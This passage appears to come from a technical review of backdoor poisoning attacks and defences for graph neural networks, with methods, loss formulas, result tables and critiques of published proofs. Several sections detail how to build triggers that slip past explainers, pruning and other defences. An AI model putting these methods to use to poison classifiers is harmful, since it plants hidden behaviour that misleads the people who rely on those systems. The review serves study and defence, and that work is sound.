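One study applied GNNExplainer to backdoored models and measured how often trigger nodes were among the three nodes that mattered most to the prediction for a poisoned node. On Cora, the rate was 42.4% for UGBA, 33.8% for DPGBA, 21.0% for GTA and 12.3% for random triggers. The attack success rate with a GCN followed the same order, at 68.3%, 59.6%, 32.5% and 18.2%. The researchers concluded that the models' predictions depended on clean neighbours and not on the triggers. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because any trigger that changes predictions will tend to rank as important.

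Their attack, BA-Logic, therefore trains triggers to be important. The attacker first selects target-class nodes with a high value of

U(v) = 1 − p(t|v) − Σ p(c|v) log p(c|v)

where p(c|v) is the probability that a clean GCN gives class c, t is the target class, and the sum runs over all classes. The score is high if the GCN doubts that the node belongs to the target class and is also unsure where else it might belong. This choice can matter a great deal. On OGB-arxiv, it raised the ASR of an older attack with one-node triggers from about 26% to 55%.

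A generator then produces a three-node trigger from the features of each node under attack. To measure a node's importance, the attacker calculates how strongly the surrogate's score for the target class responds to small changes in that node's features. The generator's training adds this loss:

L = Σ max( 0, T − (I_trigger − I_clean) )

I_trigger is the total importance of the trigger nodes, I_clean is that of the clean neighbours, and T is the margin by which I_trigger must exceed I_clean. On Cora, T is 32. If the trigger's importance is 50 and the neighbours' is 30, the loss is 12, and it reaches zero once the trigger's importance rises to 62. Without a margin, training could increase importance indefinitely and ruin the model. OGB-arxiv needs a margin of 72, which Zhang, Ma and Dai attribute to its nodes having more neighbours.

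The full objective combines this importance loss with the usual attack loss and a similarity penalty like UGBA's. The surrogate trains on poisoned nodes with their correct labels, so the generator learns which triggers work without label changes. Removing the importance loss in ablation tests reduced ASR by a wide margin, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlation.

### What the theory supports

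The paper's upper bound on the probability of success, given in the first section, provides less support. Its proof treats a triggered node's representation as a weighted average of two class averages, with weight γ on the target class and 1 − γ on the node's own class, so the distance from the target class is proportional to 1 − γ. The proof then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value, to show that a large enough deviation is improbable.

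In the proof, however, γ is the trigger's share of the node's neighbours, not the importance that GNNExplainer measured. UGBA and BA-Logic can have the same γ, so the theorem can't explain why BA-Logic does so much better. The theorem also takes the model's weights as given and doesn't involve training labels, so it doesn't explain why correct labels make a trigger harder to learn.

The last step of the proof is also wrong, because it replaces the distance between classes after applying the model's weight matrix with the distance before applying it. This can make the bound smaller than the proof justifies, so the published formula doesn't strictly follow.

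### Results with and without defences

The table gives the average ASR over GCN, GAT and GIN victims, with all attacks limited to correctly labelled nodes.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | UGBA | DPGBA | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 | 68.3% | 59.5% | 98.2% |
| Pubmed | 100 | 68.7% | 65.8% | 96.9% |
| Flickr | 200 | 68.1% | 69.4% | 99.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 200 | 70.8% | 59.5% | 98.0% |

BA-Logic reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Training took 156 seconds on OGB-arxiv, about three times as long as for UGBA.

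The budget on Cora is very large. The researchers hid half of the graph, leaving about 190 nodes in an average class, so the attacker poisons more than half of such a class. Smaller budgets still worked fairly well on Pubmed, where ASR was 62.1% with 10 poisoned nodes and 94.8% with 30.

On whole-graph tasks, BA-Logic's advantage was smaller. The researchers adapted an attack on video models that weakens the original features of target-class examples before adding the trigger. The adapted attack came within about three points of BA-Logic on two datasets and beat it by less than one point on NCI1. Weakening the original features can therefore work about as well as strengthening the trigger.

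The next results are for OGB-arxiv with defences. RIGBD, the method from *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, drops edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change. The last defence is adaptive and penalises the model during training if a single neighbour dominates a prediction.

| Defence | UGBA | DPGBA | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 62.3% | 17.4% | 96.8% |
| RobustGCN | 44.5% | 29.7% | 97.0% |
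| GNNGuard | 40.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| RIGBD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on a dominant neighbour | 44.4% | 51.7% | 80.1% |

Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that RIGBD fails because a correctly labelled node stays in the target class when it loses its trigger. But RIGBD stopped the clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA almost completely, so correct labels can't fully explain the failure.

BA-Logic kept an ASR of at least 79% against four adaptive defences on all four graphs. On Pubmed, however, the penalty on dominant neighbours lowered accuracy on the poisoned graph from about 86% to 67.2%, while accuracy on a clean graph stayed at 86.5%. A defender who trained models with and without the penalty could notice this drop as a sign of poisoning, and the labels needed to measure accuracy are all correct in a clean-label attack. On OGB-arxiv, the drop was only about four points.

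The tests did not include an outlier detector such as DOMINANT. This is an important omission because BA-Logic's similarity penalty, like UGBA's, ignores feature magnitude.

### What each attack saves and what it costs

All of the attacks below avoid false labels, but at different costs.

| Attack | Poisoned | ASR | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Picek's random subgraphs | 10% of graphs | 85–98% | A large, dense trigger |
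| PerCBA | 100 unlabelled nodes | 34–96% | Access to the victim model and changes to all other unlabelled nodes |
| Xing and colleagues' copied features | 4% of training nodes | 76–99%, averaged over classes with GraphSAGE | Lower ASR on some graphs and often a large part of the target class |
| CGBA | 38 to 138 nodes | 94–100% | The ability to edit existing nodes |
| BA-Logic | 100 to 200 nodes | 95–100% | A large budget, more computation and heavy reliance on the trigger |

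CGBA and BA-Logic keep labels correct with little or no loss of ASR, although neither has been tested against an outlier detector. Some defences now target clean-label poisoning, including DShield by Yu and colleagues. Yang, Tang and colleagues report that clean-label attacks with one-node triggers have limited success against their defence.

An attacker gains more from keeping labels correct when a defender could easily spot false ones. A clean model disagrees with about 16% of genuine labels on Cora and 34% on OGB-arxiv. With UGBA's budgets, a check that flagged every disagreement would flag about four clean nodes for each poisoned one on Cora and about 35 on OGB-arxiv. On a graph as hard to classify as OGB-arxiv, false labels are already difficult to distinguish from the model's ordinary errors, so an attacker gains less by keeping labels correct.

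## 2024 to 2026: attack and defence when examples are few

A false label is hard to spot among the thousands in OGB-arxiv, but if each class has only five labelled examples, a person can check them all in a few minutes. Each poisoned example then also makes up a large part of the training data, which changes what the model learns.

### The trade-off in image classification

The clearest evidence comes from images. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, gave a pre-trained model five new classes with five labelled images each. The attacker could alter these 25 images but not the pre-training data. Poisoning even one image per class means a poisoning rate of 20%.

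Liu and colleagues ran six existing attacks at several poisoning rates, and none achieved both a high attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy. At low rates, the model overfitted to the ordinary features of the classes and didn't learn the trigger. At high rates, it overfitted to the trigger and classified clean images less accurately. The researchers explain that the pre-trained model represents an image in much the same way with or without the trigger, and a handful of examples is too few to teach it the difference. Clean-label attacks are affected more because they can use only the five images of the target class.

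The results below are for a method that trains a new final layer on the 25 images. FLBA is the researchers' own attack.

| Attack | Labels | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| BadNet, a visible patch | Changed | 36.2% | 64.4% |
| WaNet, a slight warping | Changed | 59.7% | 46.2% |
| Refool, an added reflection | Changed | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| Label-Consistent, by Turner and colleagues | Correct | 14.5% | 55.1% |
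| FLBA | Correct | 89.1% | 65.5% |

With five classes, random guessing gives about 20%, so the Label-Consistent attack did no better than chance. The trade-off was less severe for Refool, which preserved as much clean accuracy as FLBA and still had an ASR of about 70%.

In FLBA, the attacker first designs a small patch that moves an image's representation in the pre-trained model as far as possible, so that a few examples are enough to separate images with the patch from images without it. The attacker then alters the training images with changes too faint to see, rather than pasting the patch onto them. These changes move target-class images towards the patch's representation and all other images away from it. After the victim trains on these images, whose labels are all correct, the attacker pastes the visible patch onto test images.

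The trade-off remained with this attack, which lowered clean accuracy by about six points. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the penalty that keeps target-class images close to their original representations, ASR rose from 84.8% to 94.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.1%.

FLBA also lacks one kind of stealth entirely, because the attacker alters every training image. Altering only the target-class images reduced ASR to 54.0%, while altering only the others gave 73.8%. The attacker also needs the victim's pre-trained model, since images prepared for a different model produced an ASR of about 20%, no better than chance.

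### What carries over to graphs

In graphs too, a fixed number of poisoned nodes makes up a larger share of the labelled data when there are fewer genuine labels. UGBA poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, where about 270 nodes had genuine labels. The next table keeps the 10 poisoned nodes and reduces the number of genuine labels. The last column gives the number of poisoned nodes that would preserve the original ratio of one to 27 genuine labels.

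| Genuine labels per class | Genuine labels in total | Poisoned nodes as a share of all labelled nodes | Budget at the original ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 39 | About 270 | 4% | 10 |
| 20 | 140 | 7% | 5 |
| 5 | 35 | 22% | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 59% | 0 |

With five labels per class, the target class would contain five genuine examples and ten poisoned ones. The model would probably learn the trigger, but it would also learn a distorted version of the target class, and anyone who counted the labels would notice the extra ones. An attacker who poisons only one node avoids these problems but has to teach the trigger with a single example.

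FLBA's method of hiding the trigger is harder to transfer to graphs. A pixel can change too little for anyone to see, but a Cora feature records whether a word is present, so the smallest possible change adds or removes a word. However, people can't judge a node at a glance as they can a photograph.

A graph with few labels can still have many nodes. Liu and colleagues' attacker had 25 images, while a graph with 35 labels may have thousands of unlabelled nodes that influence the labelled ones through message passing. A trigger designed to lie far from ordinary data is also what outlier detectors are built to find, so this remedy for overfitting may conflict with DPGBA's in-distribution triggers.

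### Graph prompt learning

Graph prompt learning is a common way to train a graph model when labels are scarce. A developer first trains a GNN, called the encoder, on unlabelled graphs. One widely used method makes two slightly altered copies of each graph and trains the encoder to represent the two copies similarly and other graphs differently. The encoder then stays fixed. For a new task, the user trains a small prompt, and usually a simple classifier, on a few labelled examples.

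Prompts take several forms. In ProG, also called All-in-One, the prompt is a small graph with learnable features that the user attaches to every input. In GraphPrompt, it is a list of numbers p that reweights the encoder's output:

representation of the graph = combination of p ⊙ h(v) over all nodes v

Here h(v) is the encoder's output for node v, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Both methods treat each node and its surroundings as a small graph, which turns node classification into graph classification.

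A small graph attached as a prompt to help the encoder give the right answer looks much like a trigger, which makes the encoder give the attacker's answer.

### Poison in the encoder

Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, consider an attacker who controls pre-training and knows nothing about the later task. Their attack, CrossBA, can't aim at a particular class because no classes exist yet. It uses the representation of the trigger itself as the target. The attacker minimises

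− average of s( E(G + Δ), E(Δ) ) + λ · average of s( E(G + Δ), E(G) )

where E is the encoder, Δ is a trigger of three connected nodes, G + Δ is a graph with the trigger attached, and s measures similarity. The first term makes every triggered graph look like the trigger, and the second makes it look unlike its clean version. As in FLBA, the aim is a wide gap between triggered and clean inputs. Further terms keep the encoder useful on clean graphs and make the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to.

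The attacker attaches the trigger to every pre-training graph but to none of the user's labelled examples. The target class is whichever class the user's classifier later assigns to the region of the trigger's representation. Because the attacker doesn't choose this class, the attack is less useful to, say, a fraudster who needs the label "legitimate".

Lyu and colleagues tested CrossBA with 200 shots for ProG and 100 for GraphPrompt. If a shot means one example per class, as it usually does, 200 shots on Cora's seven classes come to 1,400 labels, about half of the graph's nodes. The image study used only five examples per class. ASR was at least 87% in every CrossBA test and usually close to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most six points.

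The comparison between clean and backdoored accuracy is not fully reliable. In one test on CiteSeer, the clean model was 64% accurate and the backdoored model 90%. A backdoor is unlikely to improve accuracy by 26 points, so the clean models were probably unstable or poorly trained in some tests. Where the reported accuracy loss is small, the true loss may be larger.

The few-shot trade-off is most extreme in adapted versions of an older attack. In a test on Cora with an encoder pre-trained on Amazon products, one version had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 18%. The model probably put nearly every node in one class, so the attack would succeed even without a trigger.

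The researchers also adapted edge pruning so that it removes the smaller piece of the graph left by each cut. CrossBA's ASR stayed above 70%, and above 90% when the encoder came from a different domain. Without the term that makes the trigger resemble its neighbour, ASR fell below 20% in one setting, compared with 90% for the full attack. They did not test an outlier detector.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument that prompts help a backdoor carry over to new tasks. A prompt makes the new data resemble the pre-training data, which lowers an upper bound on the backdoor's loss. But the relevant quantity in the bound is

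2√k (k − 1) L M − average similarity

where k is the number of nodes in a graph, L limits how fast the encoder's output can change, and M limits the size of the features. For a ten-node graph, the first term is about 57 × L × M. The similarity measure used at the start of the proof never exceeds 1, so a prompt can reduce the total by very little unless L × M is small. The experiments are better evidence for the effect than the bound.

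### Poison in the prompt

*Krait* assumes that the encoder is clean and attacks prompt tuning instead. The attacker makes triggers with the prompt generator itself, so they look like ordinary prompts. The attack has three versions. In "Invoke", the attacker generates a fixed trigger on their own copy of the software and attaches it to the poisoned nodes before the victim tunes the prompt. "Interact" trains the trigger during tuning and adds the genuine prompt afterwards, while "Modify" adds the genuine prompt first.

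An extra loss term moves poisoned nodes towards the target class:

penalty = average of max( 0, 1 − [ s(v, T) − s(v, S) ] )

s(v, T) is the similarity between poisoned node v and the average representation of the target class, and s(v, S) is its similarity to the average representation of its original class. The penalty is zero only when s(v, T) exceeds s(v, S) by at least 1.

The table gives ASR on Cora with an encoder pre-trained on CiteSeer. Clean accuracy was between 85.8% and 86.8% throughout.

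| Attacker's aim | Invoke | Interact | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one class to another | 100% | 62.2% | 59.6% |
| Move all other classes to one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move each class to the next | 6.7% | 31.8% | 31.9% |

The attacker poisoned only two nodes in the first row and 22 in the second, and between 0.15% and 2% of the training nodes in the main tests. Poisoned examples were scarce but labels were not, because the researchers trained on the whole training graph, which for Cora was about 1,350 nodes.

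Other details make the result with two nodes less surprising. The trigger had ten nodes, as many as the prompt. The percentages in the first row fit a test on about 45 nodes per run, all from Cora's smallest class, and the target was the largest class. Invoke reached 94.2% with two randomly chosen nodes and 95.6% with two carefully selected ones, a difference of less than one test node. With the extra loss, the attack succeeded on about two more test nodes. The loss mattered much more when the attacker tried to get nodes from all classes classified as one. ASR was then 29.1% with random selection, 38.7% with careful selection and 100% with the added loss.

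The last row shows one way prompt tuning limits the attacker. The user tunes for only about ten rounds, which is enough to learn one association between a trigger and a class but apparently not enough to learn seven.

Krait's main setting also gives the attacker a lot of access, including some control over the loss function. In a stricter test without that access, the attacker poisoned nine nodes. ASR was 100% when the attacker's own model had the same architecture as the victim's, but 41.3% when it was a GCN and 26.7% when it was a GAT. The attackers using a GCN or GAT had more than four times as many poisoned nodes and still did worse, so knowing the victim's architecture helped more than poisoning more nodes.

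### Triggers in both text and structure

Many real graphs have text attached to their nodes, such as the abstracts in a citation network. In newer models, a language model converts this text into features, and users can download ready-made prompts from public platforms. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who publishes a poisoned prompt.

The prompt is a list of numbers that the model adds to every node's features. The model compares the result with a written description of each class and chooses the closest match. The attacker trains the prompt on clean and triggered examples, while the encoder and language model stay fixed.

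The attacker can edit a node's text but can't set its features directly. In this setting, triggers that altered only the graph's structure, including versions of GTA and UGBA, failed badly. Xue and colleagues therefore combine two triggers. A language model rewrites the target node's text to include a subtle pattern, and a generator attaches a small subgraph. The subgraph's nodes take their text from a pool of existing texts, because newly written text might stand out. The combined attack worked even when the subgraph was a single node.

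This attack corrupts a much smaller object than CrossBA does, but requires more knowledge of the task. The attacker has the labelled training set and the texts of the nodes the model will later classify. Xue and colleagues also recognise the problem from the image study. They note that a model may overfit when poisoned examples are scarce, and that a prompt has few adjustable numbers in which to store both the task and the trigger.

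### One set of triggers for several training methods

An attacker who poisons public data may not know whether the victim will use prompt learning. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) found that existing triggers transfer poorly between training methods. On Pubmed, UGBA had an ASR of 92.5% against an ordinary GAT but 38.2% against GraphPrompt, while DPGBA's ASR fell from 92.6% to 19.6%.

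The CP-GBA attack starts with real subgraphs around target-class nodes. The attacker groups these by representation and keeps one typical subgraph from each group as a trigger. The attacker then tunes a prompt and classifier on poisoned data, improves the triggers against them, and repeats both steps. Each poisoned node receives the trigger most similar to it.

CP-GBA's attack success rate (ASR), averaged over ordinary, contrastive and prompt-based victim models, was between 92% and 96% on four graphs. Its lowest average against pruning, outlier detection or RIGBD was 88%. On Cora, its average ASR was 96%, compared with 63% for UGBA and 44% for DPGBA.

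Some of these victims were very weak models. Even without an attack, GraphPrompt was only 43.3% accurate on Pubmed, which has three classes. On Cora, the results listed under GraphPrompt are an ASR of 94.9% and a clean accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 83.7% and 82.4% under GCN. A model that misclassifies two thirds of clean nodes has learned little about them, so a trigger has less evidence to outweigh. But the older attacks failed against similarly weak models, so weakness alone can't explain CP-GBA's success.

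Liu and Li also varied the number and size of triggers on Cora. ASR stayed high and nearly constant with 20 to 100 triggers, and they conclude that 20 are enough. Since 20 was the smallest number they tried, fewer might also work. They were counting the different triggers in the pool, not the poisoned nodes, so the result is little help in estimating how many nodes an attacker must poison. ASR rose with trigger size and levelled off at five nodes. UGBA needed only two nodes on OGB-arxiv, which suggests that transfer between training methods requires a larger trigger.

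The paper's theory does not prove that such triggers exist. Its main theorem states that a well-trained GNN can produce any possible output, but the proof shows only that it can produce every class label. The paper then infers that some graph gives the attacker's desired output, and treats that graph as the original graph with a trigger attached. The proof does not guarantee that this graph contains the original.

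### Fewer labels or more poison?

Measuring how label scarcity affects a backdoor requires varying the number of genuine labels while keeping the poison fixed. Neither CrossBA nor Krait does this. Each CrossBA test uses one fixed number of shots per prompt method, and Krait always trains on all the nodes. CP-GBA's budget test changes the triggers but keeps the share of labelled nodes at 20%.

The closest evidence is an image study by Liu and colleagues, which varied the number of labelled images per class from 1 to 30. FLBA's ASR was 77.1% with one image per class, then rose until it levelled off at about 15 images. But FLBA normally poisons the whole training set, so the amount of poison appears to have grown with the number of labelled images. The rise could come from more poisoned examples, a better-trained model or both.

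A test on graphs could keep the number of poisoned nodes at ten while using 5, 20 and 40 genuine labels per class, then repeat the runs with the poisoned share fixed. If ASR fell as genuine labels were added in the first series but stayed level in the second, the ratio of poisoned to genuine labels would be the main cause of the drop. Without such a test, high ASR in experiments described as "few-shot" is weak evidence that scarce labels make a GNN easier or harder to backdoor.

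### A defender with few clean samples

Defenders may also have few examples to work with, such as a suspect model and only a small set of nodes known to be clean. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on those nodes, often fails to remove the backdoor. The reason can be seen in a simple linear model.

Let w be the model's weights for the target class and u the trigger's features, so that w · u is the model's response to the trigger. One training step on a clean node with features x changes that response by

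η (y − p)(x · u)

where η is the step size, y is 1 if the node belongs to the target class and 0 if not, and p is the probability the model gives that class. If clean nodes have none of the trigger's features, x · u is zero and fine-tuning doesn't affect the backdoor at all. If they share some features, the change is still small, because a model that already classifies clean nodes well has y − p close to zero. More clean data helps only if it includes nodes that resemble the trigger or that the model gets wrong.

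Liu and colleagues tested this on images. FLBA's ASR was still above 80% after ten rounds of fine-tuning on the original images without the attacker's changes. With clean images from another dataset, ASR fell sharply at first but was still 77.5% after ten rounds. In prompt learning, the standard procedure keeps the encoder fixed, so the user doesn't change the weights that CrossBA corrupts.

GRAPHNAD, a defence for GNNs, tries to get more information from each clean sample. It uses about 3% of the clean data, which would be eight of Cora's 270 labelled nodes, or roughly one per class. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to serve as a teacher, then trains the suspect model to match the teacher's attention, a summary of where activity inside each layer is strongest. Attention maps constrain how the model reaches its answer, while labels specify only the correct class. However,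 if the teacher still responds to the trigger after fine-tuning, matching its attention on clean nodes is unlikely to remove the suspect model's own response.

GCleaner addresses the missing trigger by reconstructing a likely one from the suspect model. It then attaches this trigger to clean samples and trains the model to ignore it, a process called unlearning. In the formula above, x now contains the trigger's features and the model's prediction is wrong, so neither factor is close to zero and each training step weakens the backdoor. This requires a good reconstruction, which should be easier for a single fixed trigger, as in CrossBA, than for the node-specific triggers of GTA and UGBA.

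## 2023 to 2026: how models overfit to poisoned samples, and how defenders use it

GRAPHNAD and GCleaner repair a model that already contains a backdoor. Other defenses monitor the model during training, because a model often fits poisoned samples sooner and more closely than clean ones. This approach comes from image classification and works less reliably on graphs.

### Low loss as a sign of poisoning

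Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 defence for image models, uses the observation that loss falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), the defender isolates the samples with the lowest loss in the early epochs (passes through the training data) and later makes the model unlearn them.

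The linear model that showed why fine-tuning often fails also suggests why the loss falls faster on poisoned samples. In that model, a training step on one sample changes another sample's score in proportion to the product of their features. Poisoned samples all contain the trigger, so this product can be large even if they have nothing else in common, and training on each one speeds up the learning of the others. Clean samples of one class usually share a less consistent pattern, so the effect is weaker among them. By the same reasoning, poisoning fewer samples weakens the effect, which makes the poison harder to detect but also weakens the backdoor.

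ABL tries to widen the gap by multiplying each sample's ordinary loss ℓ by a sign:

ABL loss = sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

While a sample's loss is above the threshold γ, training lowers it as usual. Below γ, the sign turns negative, so training raises the loss. Clean samples should stay near γ, and poisoned samples should fall well below it. With γ at 0.5, the model assigns a probability of about 61% to a typical clean sample's label. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this separation, because it also raises the loss of poisoned samples that fall below γ.

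Some clean samples, like poisoned ones, are easy to learn and have a low loss. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) therefore splits the data by loss within each class first, and later across all classes. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, look for clean samples instead of poisoned ones. They add up the model's uncertainty about each sample over training and keep the samples with a high total, since models are usually more certain about poisoned samples.

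### Learning the trigger or memorising the nodes

A low loss can mean either that the model learned the trigger or that it memorised the poisoned nodes. To tell which, a researcher who knows which nodes are poisoned can retrain the model without one of them and test that node with its trigger attached. The figures below are invented to show the two extremes.

| What the model learned | Probability of target class, node in training | Probability of target class, node left out | Difference |
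|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger, as a shortcut | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| The individual node | 98% | 10% | 88 points |

The difference is a common measure of memorisation. Only a model like the one in the first row has a high attack success rate (ASR), so a working backdoor involves little memorisation in this sense. Despite its name, the memorisation loss in DPGBA also encourages a shortcut, because it gives all triggered nodes similar representations.

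Early loss should be better for detecting a shortcut than for detecting memorised nodes. When poisoned samples share a trigger, learning one helps the model learn the others, whereas it has to learn each memorised node separately.

### XGBD: a small gap on whole graphs

In *XGBD*, Guan, Du and Liu (2023) tested the basic idea on AIDS and on ENZYMES, a set of proteins with six classes. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs and trained a GIN model. The average loss gap between poisoned and clean graphs was widest after one epoch, so they isolated the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss at that point. Only 28.57% of the isolated graphs in AIDS and 38.23% in ENZYMES were poisoned. Random selection would give about 10%, so the loss was informative, but the method missed most of the poisoned graphs. Guan and colleagues suggest that a model learns a trigger made of connections less easily than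 a patch on an image.

XGBD widens the gap by testing how well a small part of each graph supports the model's prediction:

1. The defender trains a GIN on the poisoned data with the loss (ℓ − γ)², where γ is 0.5. Like ABL's loss, this should hold clean graphs near γ.
2. An explanation method called SubgraphX finds the small subgraph that contributes most to each prediction.
3. The defender adds the subgraph's immediate neighbours, in case the search missed part of the trigger.
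4. The model classifies this piece alone, and the defender flags the graph if the loss on its given label is at most 0.00001.

In a poisoned graph, the trigger contains nearly all the evidence for the label, so the loss stays low when most of the graph is missing. The evidence in a clean graph is more spread out, so the loss rises. In one test, every poisoned subgraph had a loss below 0.005, and more than 99% of clean subgraphs had a higher loss.

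The table compares XGBD with ABL by AUC and accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of graphs the defender correctly identifies as clean or poisoned.

| Dataset | Attack | ABL: accuracy, AUC | XGBD: accuracy, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | SBA | 89%, 84% | 98%, 94% |
| MUTAG | GTA | 88%, 76% | 97%, 88% |
| AIDS | SBA | 89%, 83% | 93%, 78% |
| AIDS | GTA | 89%, 84% | 96%, 74% |
| ENZYMES | SBA | 89%, 83% | 96%, 96% |
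| ENZYMES | GTA | 88%, 67% | 93%, 88% |

With 10% of the graphs poisoned, a defender who flagged nothing would be 90% accurate, so an accuracy of 93% is only three percentage points better than that. ABL flagged a tenth of the graphs and was 89% accurate, which means that about 45% of the graphs it flagged were poisoned. On AIDS, ABL had a higher AUC than XGBD.

The comparison with ABL also has a flaw, because Guan and colleagues give ABL's loss as (ℓ − γ) · ℓ, without the sign function. This equals (ℓ − γ/2)² minus a constant, which is XGBD's own loss with a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If they ran the formula as printed, the comparison mainly measures the benefit of the explanations. In a test that added XGBD's components one at a time, the explanations accounted for most of the improvement, raising AUC from 81% to 92%. Adding neighbours and the new loss then raised it to 94%.

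XGBD's subgraph limit also suited the triggers in these tests. It was four nodes for MUTAG and AIDS, where triggers had about three to four nodes, and six for ENZYMES, where they had about six to seven. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger size, but on MUTAG, detection still worked when the trigger covered anywhere from 15% to 40% of the graph, and larger triggers made it more stable.

The main practical problem is that SubgraphX is slow. It took about 88 seconds per ENZYMES graph, or nearly 15 hours for all 600. PGExplainer, another explanation method, took about one second per graph and was often nearly as accurate.

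### MADE: homophily, loss and masked edges

In *MADE*, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) found that low loss identifies poisoned graphs well on some datasets and fails completely on others. They used GTA to poison 10% of the training graphs, then isolated an equal number of suspects. The first two rows of the table show the share of suspects that were poisoned, and the last two show homophily, which they measured as the average cosine similarity between the features of connected nodes.

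| | AIDS | PROTEINS | PROTEINS_full | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation by ABL | 34.0% | 90.0% | 10.1% | 92.9% |
| Isolation by MADE | 82.0% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Homophily, poisoned graphs | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Homophily, clean graphs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On PROTEINS_full, ABL did no better than chance. On ENZYMES it found 93% of the poisoned graphs, while selection by loss in the XGBD study found only 38%. The studies used different training procedures, so how well low loss identifies poisoned graphs seems to depend on training as well as on the data.

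MADE first flags graphs whose homophily is more than one standard deviation from the training-set average. On the AIDS dataset, the published averages and spreads imply a cut-off of about 0.92. This is three standard deviations below the clean average and about one above the poisoned average, so it should catch most poisoned graphs and few clean ones. If this yields too few suspects, the defender adds the graphs with the lowest ordinary loss after brief training. The defender treats the graphs with the highest loss as a clean set.

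Unlearning the suspected samples directly greatly reduced accuracy, by more than 15% on PROTEINS by the time the backdoor was gone. One likely reason is that raising the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the label's probability, pushes the label's score down in proportion to 1 − p. This push is still 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01, so training keeps distorting the model after it has stopped predicting the label. MADE lowers p itself, which gives a push of p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at the same point.

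A poisoned graph also contains plenty of genuine structure, so MADE weakens suspicious edges instead of discarding whole graphs. It scores each node by its average cosine similarity to its neighbours, after a learned layer has transformed the nodes' representations. Edges between nodes in the top 90% of scores keep their full weight. MADE masks every other edge by multiplying its message by the similarity of its two nodes. The model trains normally on the supposedly clean graphs, with a penalty if masking changes its output. MADE also masks edges in new graphs, so it can weaken triggers after training.

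Lin and colleagues tested MADE against GTA on whole graphs and against UGBA on single nodes. For nodes, the isolation step provides the masks, so the learned layer is unnecessary. The table gives attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, averaged over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

| Data | No defence | ABL | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, whole graphs | 99.9%, 96.4% | 33.0%, 90.1% | 2.7%, 93.9% |
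| PROTEINS, whole graphs | 100%, 68.4% | 46.4%, 48.6% | 0%, 71.8% |
| ENZYMES, whole graphs | 100%, 35.6% | 26.7%, 16.7% | 0%, 39.6% |
| Cora, nodes | 90.3%, 80.4% | 67.7%, 74.5% | 1.7%, 76.4% |
| Pubmed, nodes | 82.6%, 81.7% | 61.2%, 70.5% | 3.3%, 79.5% |
| OGB-arxiv, nodes | 64.8%, 62.1% | 12.6%, 35.5% | 0.02%, 59.7% |
| Flickr, nodes | 85.3%, 44.0% | 23.1%, 28.3% | 0.3%, 41.0% |

ABL's accuracy on ENZYMES equaled random guessing among six classes, so its lower ASR there doesn't make it a useful defense. MADE was far better on every dataset, but its averages include some large losses of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.9% with GraphSAGE on Cora and from 81.9% to 71.7% with a GCN on Pubmed.

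An ASR of zero on PROTEINS is also suspiciously low. The task has two classes, and the model misclassifies over a quarter of clean graphs, so ordinary errors should put some triggered graphs in the target class. MADE may have trained the model not to predict that class when the trigger is present.

Low homophily is a strong sign of GTA but a weaker sign of later attacks. On OGB-arxiv, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measured the average similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. It was 0.83 for clean nodes and −0.10 for GTA's trigger nodes, but 0.80 for those of UGBA, a later attack.

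### LoSplit: catching the gap before it closes

In graph classification, the training graphs share no edges, so their losses affect one another only through the model's weights. In node classification, message passing also mixes the features of poisoned and clean nodes. This is why Yu and colleagues, who developed DShield, consider a fast fall in loss an unreliable sign of poisoning on graphs.

*LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned nodes converge early, both in attacks that add trigger nodes and in attacks that change only features. Their low loss then gradually spreads to nearby clean nodes until the two groups' losses overlap. Jin and colleagues call this class-coherent loss drift.

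The linear model shows how edges can cause such drift. Suppose a poisoned node has one trigger node and four ordinary neighbours, one of which is a clean node that also has four neighbours. Each layer takes an unweighted average of a node's features and its neighbours' features, and no two nodes share any features. Learning the poisoned node would not affect the clean one without message passing, which puts the features of both nodes into each of their averages. The dot product of these two averages is 2/(6 × 5), or 0.067, compared with 1/6, or 0.167, for the poisoned node's average with itself. Every step that raises the poisoned node's target-class score by 1 therefore raises its clean neighbour's score by 0.4.

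This lowers the neighbour's loss only if the neighbour also has the target label. After a dirty-label attack on a graph with high homophily, most neighbours of a poisoned node probably have the label of its true class, so the same change would raise their loss. Some of the drift must therefore have another cause, such as clean target-class nodes that speed one another up.

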